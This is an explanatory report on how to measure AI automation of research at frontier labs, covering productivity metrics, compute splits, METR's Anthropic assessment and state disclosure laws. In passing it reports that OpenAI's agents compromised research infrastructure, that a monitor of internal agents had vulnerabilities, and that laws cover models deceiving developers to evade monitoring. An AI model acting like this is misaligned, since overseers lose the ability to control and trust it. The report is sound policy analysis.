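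Engineers may also write code that works but hardly matters. Kwa gives examples from METR, including a tool that diagrams a project's tasks and a second version of a statistical analysis written for a single check. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush guesses that AI code is 1.5 times longer and that about half of it has very little value, which would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code.

The table compares these assumptions using the simplest version of the model. The last column uses a formula that Kwa takes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which the overall pace of research rises in proportion to uplift^0.55 when computing power stays the same.

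| Assumption | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | Overall pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's simplest case | 8 times | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Coding took a third of the time | 8 times | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Coding took two thirds of the time | 8 times | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| AI also makes other work 1.3 times faster | 8 times | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| AI code is 1.83 times longer | 4.4 times | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Rush's guess | 2.5 times | 1.6 | 1.3 |

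The same published figure is therefore compatible with research going 30% faster or more than twice as fast. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. Anthropic could narrow the range with data it already has, for instance by asking AI to delete every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing how much is left.

### When activity and progress diverge

Coding is one of several steps between an idea and a better model, so as it speeds up, the slower steps begin to limit progress. Anthropic reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. If a lab produces eight times as many code changes but its reviewers can properly check only twice as many, it has to leave most of the changes waiting or merge them with less scrutiny. If it merges them, its activity figures keep rising, but the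 mistakes may turn up months later in a failed training run.

Experiments also need computing power. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments overnight, but if the lab has enough computing power for only ten, someone has to choose the best ten. The amount of code would then rise much faster than the number of useful results. Work that researchers do only because AI has made it faster also tends to be less valuable, because they presumably did the most important things first, even when those took days.

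Chan and colleagues warn that AI might do nearly all of the work at a lab while one task that only people can do still limits progress. Automating that task would barely change measures of how much work AI does, but could greatly accelerate progress. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 90% of the work almost instantly, research would go 10 times faster. If it did 99%, research would go 100 times faster, although AI's share of the work would have risen by only nine percentage points.

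### When a measure becomes a target

Staff who think somebody is watching can easily inflate activity figures. A Meta employee built a leaderboard that ranked the company's roughly 85,000 workers by the tokens they used. Their total use exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, according to Fortune (2026). The Decoder reports that some employees left agents running for hours to raise their numbers, which would inflate measured running time as well as token counts. Amazon told its staff that token use would not affect their performance reviews, but several worried that managers looked at it anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in July that both companies had dropped their internal tracking after employees set bots to work on useless tasks.

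Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for lines of code, and nothing suggests that OpenAI's researchers inflated their agents' hours. But Amazon's experience shows that this may not be enough to keep a number reliable once a company has made it important, and both labs have now published theirs.

Labs also have reasons to prefer some results. Toner and colleagues note that a company may share information selectively to attract investment. OpenAI published the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays to inform public debate, then reused it in an essay on why businesses will find more work worth giving to AI. Chan and colleagues say that labs might instead understate automation because they fear government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations could run the staff surveys with a standard method, so that a lab could not choose its own questions.

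Bodkin and colleagues observe that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said what level of any of these metrics would make it limit its use of AI in research. A lab that set such a threshold would have a stronger reason to keep the metric below it. A threshold for agent hours, for example, would favour agents that do the same work in less time.

Other measures stop working because AI improves. The share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes went from almost nothing to over 80% in about fifteen months, and it can't rise above 100%. METR measured uplift by randomly assigning developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, but developers came to value AI so much that METR could no longer run a fair comparison. If developers avoid the experiment, or hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the remaining tasks make AI look less useful than it is. In February, METR (2026) considered shorter, more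 intensive experiments with higher pay, along with questionnaires and records of how developers use AI.

Such records are biased the other way, towards overstating the gain from AI. In another study that month, METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how long the work in seven employees' coding sessions would have taken without AI. The sessions leave out work people did without AI, often because AI wasn't much help, so the time saved in them probably overstates the total gain. The judge also estimated times for experienced engineers in general, but the employees were mostly doing work they specialised in and would have finished sooner.

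## What could the division of a lab's computing power reveal?

A frontier lab uses its computing power mainly to serve customers, train the models it releases, run experiments, and operate AI agents that work for its researchers. The experiments include trial runs that prepare for a final training run, tests of new methods, and the generation of training data. The agents' share bears most directly on AI R&D automation, because agents need computing power to write code and analyse results. Outsiders have almost no data on that share.

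Published breakdowns often have only two categories, "R&D" and "inference", where "inference" means serving customers. A research agent that debugs a training run is also doing inference, but its computing is counted as R&D and can't be separated from that of much larger experiments.

### Why the agents' share matters most

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat research effort as the product of three inputs: human researchers, computing for experiments, and inference by AI researchers. In their model, one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort by about

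*γ* × *S*

*S* is the share of all R&D spending, including pay, that goes to inference by research agents. The factor *γ* describes how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more agents. Existing studies imply that *γ* is between 0.15 and 0.3.

The formula uses the budget share because of a standard argument about costs. A lab that spends its money well keeps adding agents until the last dollar spent on them yields as much research as the last dollar spent on staff or experiments. If agents then account for 20% of the budget, 10% more agents should yield about 2% more research effort. A lab may misjudge what its agents contribute, but the share still shows how valuable its managers think the agents are.

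Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would accelerate without any extra staff or chips if each additional point on the index made research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the current effect at 9%, based on how much AI engineers say the technology helps them. Their formula implies that agents must take 30% to 60% of R&D spending for an effect of 9%, and 50% to 100% for an effect of 15%. If a lab disclosed a share of only 5%, the formula would imply an effect of at most 1.5%, so either the engineers had overstated their gains or the formula was wrong. The estimates of *γ* are shaky because they combine two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

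For the agents' share of spending, Cunningham and colleagues' list of existing evidence has the entry "No data available".

### Estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic

The most detailed public breakdown covers OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI took the company's computing expenses from press reports and estimated the cost of renting the chips for the final training run of each model released over about a year. It put R&D computing at around $5 billion, including about $500 million for final training runs. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, training data, basic research and any other R&D computing.

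The table combines this estimate with newer ones. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the total cloud bills, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives OpenAI's split for 2025. Epoch AI derived Anthropic's split from reports in The Information. The 2024 figure for serving customers is the total minus R&D.

| Lab and year | Total | Serving customers | All R&D | Final training runs | Research agents |
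|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | $1.8 billion | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $16.3 billion | About half | About half | Unknown | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $6.8 billion | $2.7 billion | $4.1 billion | Unknown | Unknown |

Final training runs seem to be a small part of R&D elsewhere too. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models.

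In 2024, research agents probably accounted for very little of the $4.5 billion, because coding agents could do so little. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were running for more hours than its research staff worked, so the 2024 breakdown is a poor guide to how the company divides its R&D computing now.

R&D's share of the total is also a poor guide to how much research a lab does. At OpenAI, that share fell from about three quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, but Epoch AI projected that the company's R&D spending on computing would rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion. The share fell because spending on serving customers grew even faster.

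### What securities filings separate

US accounting rules require public companies to disclose their total R&D expense in audited accounts, but not how much of it went to training runs, experiments or agents. For financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, a new standard will also require them to show how much of each main expense line consists of items such as employee pay and depreciation. This should help readers estimate how much of a lab's R&D budget goes to people. But the standard sorts costs by what a company bought, so the cost of renting chips for agents and for experiments can still appear as one amount.

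In October 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus for its first public share offering. Its "compute and infrastructure" expense was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts the third-quarter expense at $9.9 billion. Sacra warns that this expense covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the service.

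One could try to estimate a lab's research computing costs from its gross margin. In the second quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $11.6 billion and a computing expense of about $5.6 billion. R&D World reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis put Anthropic's gross margin on inference at more than 70% in May, and later at above 85% for one model, Opus 4.8. If a 70% margin applied to all revenue, serving customers would have cost $3.5 billion, leaving 38% of the computing expense for research and other uses. At 85%, it would have cost $1.7 billion, leaving 69%. Neither estimate shows how much of the remainder went to running agents and how much to experiments.

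The total also depends on prices and contracts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, calculates that Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 but only 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. The figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, attribute much of that quarter's loss to $5 billion of short-term computing, for which Anthropic paid well above its long-term rates. Anthropic is also moving from cloud services to equipment leases, which accountants treat more like investments. Paying short-term rates or switching to leases can change the reported expense even when the chips do the same work.

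Strauss and O'Reilly want AI companies to report token volumes and the revenue and cost per token, as oil producers must report how many barrels they produce and at what cost. Multiplying customers' tokens by the cost per token would give a much better estimate of what it costs to serve them. Readers could then subtract this estimate from the lab's total computing cost, but the remainder would still combine all the lab's research.

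The division of a lab's computing power also matters to investors, because in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Investors can't tell from a total computing bill how far that plan has advanced.

SpaceX's prospectus, which covers xAI, includes a figure for the computing that Anthropic rents from SpaceX. Your AI Reference (2026), citing CNBC, says Anthropic will pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, though either company can cancel with 90 days' notice. That is $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025. The figure does not show how Anthropic uses the chips or how xAI divides the computing it keeps.

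OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier. This figure doesn't show how OpenAI used its computing power either.

### Two labs with the same accounts

Suppose two labs each have revenue of $15 billion, spend $10 billion on computing and pay their research staff $2 billion. Lab A gives 2% of its computing to research agents and lab B gives them 20%, mostly taken from experiments.

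| Use of computing | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Final training runs | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Experiments | $4.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Research agents | $0.2 billion | $2.0 billion |

Both labs report the same revenue, computing costs, gross margin and R&D expense ($7 billion, including pay). If they use the same kinds of chips, their chip counts and electricity use can match too. An investor or a regulator could not tell from any of these figures which lab relies more on agents.

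By Cunningham and colleagues' formula, however, a model that scores one point higher would raise research effort by only 0.4% to 0.9% at lab A, but by 4% to 9% at lab B. Lab B has far more to gain from each new model, and the accounts don't show this difference.

Some published figures would differ if lab B instead took the computing from serving customers. With the same revenue, it would spend $3.2 billion on serving customers and $8.8 billion on R&D. Its gross margin would be 79%, compared with 67% at lab A. But an outsider would see the same numbers if lab B had found a cheaper way to serve customers and put the savings into larger experiments. If both labs reported computing as a single expense, their published figures would not show even this difference.

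### Capital share of research spending

A lab could publish a simpler measure, the capital share of its research spending:

research computing / (research computing + pay of research staff)

Chan and colleagues consider this share and the distribution of computing across activities relatively easy for companies to track. They suggest that companies report both to governments confidentially, possibly as industry-wide totals. The share should rise as computing replaces people's work, but in the example it is 71% at both labs, because it counts a dollar spent on experiments the same as a dollar spent on agents.

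AI research also had a high capital share before agents could do much of it. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) estimated how much computing and skilled researchers each contributed to progress in two image-recognition tasks, which implied a capital share of 29% to 44%, compared with less than 20% in most other US science and engineering. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that researchers' salaries made up only about a third of the cost of training models. A high capital share may therefore just mean that AI experiments need a lot of chips. A change in the share is more informative, particularly if the lab also reports how its spending on experiments changed.

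### How quickly a lab can move its chips

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI restricted some of its own research and reported how its use of computing power changed. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August, it found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities and restricted Astra to more secure research environments.

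In the following week, the number of processors allocated to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%. The number allocated to other model classes rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra's share of the computing OpenAI analysed fell from about a quarter to about a tenth, while the total fell by only about 2%.

A lab can redirect a large amount of computing within days, even though its total capacity changes slowly. Anthropic, for example, typically contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. An annual or quarterly average could therefore miss a short but important change in how the lab uses that capacity. If a lab raised the share of computing used by its agents from 2% to 20% for two weeks of a 13-week quarter, the quarterly average would be less than 5%.

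OpenAI's data cover only some of its reinforcement learning and divide it by model rather than by purpose. They don't show how quickly the company could move chips from experiments to research agents. The other work also didn't necessarily replace what OpenAI lost, since a processor may contribute less when it works on an older model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* calls the episode "a measurement of what a safety restriction achieves inside one company". The restriction sharply reduced work on one class of model but barely reduced the amount of computing in use.

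### When the share misleads

Like a token count, the agents' share can fall while agents do more work, because they keep needing less computing for each task. If lab B halves the computing its agents need per task and gives them 50% more tasks, their share of its computing falls from 20% to 15%. Such gains are already common in customer service. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped cut the cost of serving customers by 20%. The same saving on research agents would let a lab run 25% more of them with the same computing.

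The share can also understate agents' influence, as token counts do. If an agent spends ten minutes designing an experiment that then occupies thousands of chips for a week, the lab counts that week of computing under experiments, as it would if a person had designed it. To address this, a lab could also record how much of its experimental computing went to runs that agents designed or started.

R&D's share of all the lab's computing is even easier to misread. It can rise because the lab has begun larger experiments, or because the lab has lost customers and moved the freed chips to research. Either can happen without agents doing more of the work.

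Outsiders who count chips or measure electricity use can estimate only the total. Epoch AI converts reported power capacity into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, using the mix of chips that manufacturers sold and the power each type needs. Its median estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A fifth of the median is about 350,000 chips, much less than the interval's width of 940,000.

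The estimates are harder to make for labs that share or rent their chips. Google DeepMind's interval runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because Epoch AI doesn't know how Google divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and other products. An OpenAI memo to investors implied that Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for the year was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

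## What have outside evaluators found with access to internal data?

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, a team from METR used unpublished figures from inside Anthropic to look for signs that AI R&D there was accelerating. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR guessed that AI caused most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can check only part of the argument.

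### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. According to a passage of the assessment that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic also showed the team its own estimates of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model.

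METR did not try out any unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received permission to do so, so it relied on scores from Anthropic. METR did learn when each model became available to most employees, and that date can place a model on a timeline even if Anthropic never released it.

METR got more access than it expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that check midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

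### A steeper line since October 2025

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As Anthropic had done in April, METR compared the slope of the scores before and after a break, which METR placed in October 2025. The later slope was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the earlier rate was 16 points a year, roughly what Anthropic's April chart implied, the later rate would be about 30, with an interval of 24 to 45. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

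| Analysis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier published estimate, without the newest internal models | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much. A point on the index has no natural size. The harder the tasks that only the newest models can do are assumed to be, relative to the rest, the more points solving them earns and the steeper the recent trend looks. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed distribution of difficulty gives estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. Better statistics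 can't settle which assumption is right while so many fit the data. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which leaves fewer hard tasks for measuring the newest models.

METR offers two explanations for the lower estimate of 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress. Part of the later rise would then be scores catching up with earlier progress, and 1.9 would be too high. For example, if the true earlier rate was 20 points a year instead of 16, a later rate of 30 would be an acceleration of only 1.5. The other is that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make its own record a better guide than the pooled one.

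METR's judgement that progress had roughly doubled rests on both the index and evidence that Anthropic redacted. The team was not unanimous.

### Why METR credits AI with most of it

METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute and confidently ruled out the most obvious rival explanation for the steeper trend, which is that compute grew faster than before. Models improve when labs train them with more compute, but labs were already increasing it quickly before October 2025, so continuing at the same rate would not steepen the trend. For example, if every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a model's score, a lab that increases its compute tenfold every year gains 10 points a year, and its trend line stays straight. To steepen the line, the lab would have to increase compute faster, say a hundredfold in a year.

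The remaining possible causes are AI assistance, extra staff, more computing for experiments and better ideas. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

This guess can be read as AI's share of the additional progress. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI's contribution would have been 1.2. That contribution would therefore have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the same 80% would mean a factor of about 1.2, and if it rose to 3, about 2.1.

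The interviews give some idea of how AI could have had this effect. One researcher said staff used to skip some experiments because an idea needed a day or two of work before anyone could test it, and that with AI they test far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it came from AI.

METR understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers reported "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. The 80% figure mostly reflects AI helping people do research.

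The claim that AI is responsible for the acceleration is much harder to check than the acceleration itself. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is keeping the pace high. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

### Twelve times faster at work, twice as fast overall

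Anthropic staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls on how much the most capable internal model sped up their own work. The average answer in October was about 12 times, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

The polls and the twofold estimate can both be right, because a researcher's speed is only one input to the pace of progress. Cotra calculates how much researcher uplift it would take to double overall progress.

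Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to provide all of the acceleration. For overall progress to double, work on methods must speed up by a factor of

2 + (old progress from compute / old progress from methods)

The factor is 3 if methods and compute used to contribute equally, and 2.5 if methods contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

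Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important, so progress on methods rises with the square root of researchers' work. To make progress two to three times faster without more chips, AI would have to multiply that work by four to nine. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster, so the uplift has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the required uplift after several months of accelerated progress is about 10, close to the 12 in the polls.

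The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because the conversion from productivity to progress is so uncertain. If progress rises as a fixed power of productivity, a twelvefold uplift makes progress about 1.6 times as fast under the conversion Anthropic used in April, and 2.6 times as fast under Todd's.

Staff who responded by clicking an emoji may also have been thinking mainly of the tasks they give to AI, which is a narrower measure than Cotra's. For Cotra, a tenfold uplift means that a researcher thinks, reads, talks and types ten times faster, as if ten days passed inside the company for every day outside. Redwood Research used a similar definition in April and included meetings.

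### What Anthropic told the public

METR has also reviewed two of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. In the first, from February 2026, Anthropic rated this risk very low for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but was persuaded by evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests.

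Much of Anthropic's other evidence was not public either. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Ordinary readers of the February report had to trust Anthropic's summary of both.

For the August report, METR could compare what Anthropic published with what it kept private. Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate (Benzinga, 2026). Its private central estimate was a speedup factor of just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators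 implied an acceleration of 1.97.

The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, attaches consequences to a factor of 2. According to Cotra, under the version that took effect in July, Anthropic reaches the threshold for dramatic acceleration when it sees or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause.

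METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets the November assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

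In August, outsiders without the private report would have known only that Anthropic put the factor below 2. They learned from METR in November how close to 2 it was.

### How much readers have to take on trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's assessment without METR's agreement. METR could say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the missing material mattered to a conclusion. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

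Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a rival that knew which obstacles Anthropic had overcome, and how, would know where to assign its own researchers. But outsiders would need much the same details to test the claim that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, or METR's finding, reported by Lorica, that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

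Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished evidence makes a stronger case than the published index. It may, but METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain too, so publishing all of it might not settle the disagreement.

Readers also have to rely on METR's independence. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

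The "twice as fast" assessment also covers only well-specified tasks whose results a program or a language model can grade, and METR's public time horizons are similarly biased towards such tasks. If models are improving more slowly at other parts of research, such as deciding which project to abandon, the figure overstates Anthropic's progress towards automating research as a whole.

The assessment also covers a single company. The 1.4 figure includes other developers' models, but METR did not have comparable internal data from OpenAI or Google DeepMind for this estimate. Either company could have sped up more than Anthropic, or not at all.

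Even so, the assessment changed some well-informed people's minds. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who has modelled AI R&D acceleration in detail, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic had already published higher figures, including an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's. METR's estimate of 1.9 was not far from Anthropic's figures, but it added the judgement of people who don't work at the company.

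### Different terms at OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work on its premises: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them have described their terms in some detail, and the table compares those terms with METR's at Anthropic.

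| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 11 weeks, August to October 2026 | 6 weeks from early December 2026 | 4 months |
| Subject | How much progress has sped up, and why | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Whether models try to subvert their alignment or human control |
| Unreleased models | Saw scores and dates but did not use the models | Can use at least one | Will assess models during training and internal deployment, within agreed limits |
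| Publication | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Outside evaluators differ in what they may publish about unreleased models. METR never used Anthropic's unreleased models, but it could publish an estimate that included them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce staff will have direct access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, including the model's raw reasoning, but may publish results only on released models. If they found that the internal model was far more capable than the released ones, they could not tell the public. The unredacted report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

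OpenAI lists its assessors' subjects as alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which leaves out how fast its research is going. An earlier three-week exercise at OpenAI by METR and Redwood Research also dealt with monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports that the exercise found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. Tests like these can show whether agents are under control, but the agents could double the pace of research without the tests detecting it.

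Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person pilot that is longer than METR's work at Anthropic and involves more than twice the effort. But Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

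Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two plan a fuller assessment with broader access for early 2027, but its planned subject is again OpenAI's alignment tests.

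## What must labs tell governments about systems they have not released?

Outside evaluators see what a lab agrees to show them. A law can require disclosure without the lab's consent, but most duties in AI laws begin when a developer releases a model. Three US states have comprehensive laws on frontier AI. As of early December 2026, only California's is in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

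To compare these laws, suppose AI leads 26% of a lab's R&D work at the end of December 2026, the share Anthropic reported for August, and 52% at the end of March 2027. The lab releases nothing in between. Would any government find out, and when?

### California's summaries of internal use

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on large developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

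A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Internal use does not count, nor does giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation. If Claude Mythos Preview exceeded the computing threshold, Anthropic's report was due by the time partners got access, six weeks after its own staff did.

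Every three months, a large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office in writing.

In the hypothetical case, this summary is the report most likely to show the change, but the lab could comply with the law without mentioning it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Faster research is not on this list. The lab might report the increase on the grounds that agents with twice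 as much work have more chances to evade control. Or it might conclude that the risk is still low and leave out both percentages, because the law does not require specific figures in the summary.

The lab also has a lot of control over what it assesses. It must publish and follow a framework for managing risks from internal use. If the framework schedules quarterly reviews of AI R&D automation, the Office might hear about the doubling in spring 2027, but with annual reviews it might hear nothing until the following year. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but an accurate statement can leave out a lot, as Anthropic's public estimate of its speed-up did in August.

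The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At its second-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in about 11 minutes.

The Office must restrict the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office will publish yearly anonymised information about critical safety incidents, but not about internal use. The law expressly allows it to pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but this provision does not cover the internal-use summaries. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill made assessments of internal use subject to public disclosure, and amendments made them confidential.

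Incident reports would not fill the gap, because a lab whose automation doubles without anything going wrong has no incident to report. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, even if it involves only internal use. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An employee could also alert the state attorney general. The bill's new whistleblower protections cover staff responsible for managing the risk of such incidents, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken this law or created a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who had only noticed that agents were doing twice as much work would not be protected.

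### New York's copy and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act will require much the same summaries. Large developers will send them every three months to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The act defines catastrophic risk the same way California does, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so a lab could probably send both states nearly the same document. The law firm Davis Polk notes that labs must report incidents to New York within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

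Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Yearly audits start in 2028, and the lab must publish a summary and a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it (Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The public would therefore wait at least nine months after the end of the hypothetical quarter for these documents. The auditor checks whether the lab complied with the law and assesses its internal controls. If the lab followed its own rules while automation doubled, it could pass the audit without the auditor mentioning the increase.

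### Why release is a poor trigger

Legislators have practical reasons to tie labs' duties to a model's release. A release has a public date, and it is when customers first face any risk from the product. Internal deployment has no obvious starting point. A lab might let five engineers try a half-trained model on Monday and fifty on Thursday, train it further, and open it to all staff three weeks later. If the law required a full report at every step, officials could receive dozens of reports on one model.

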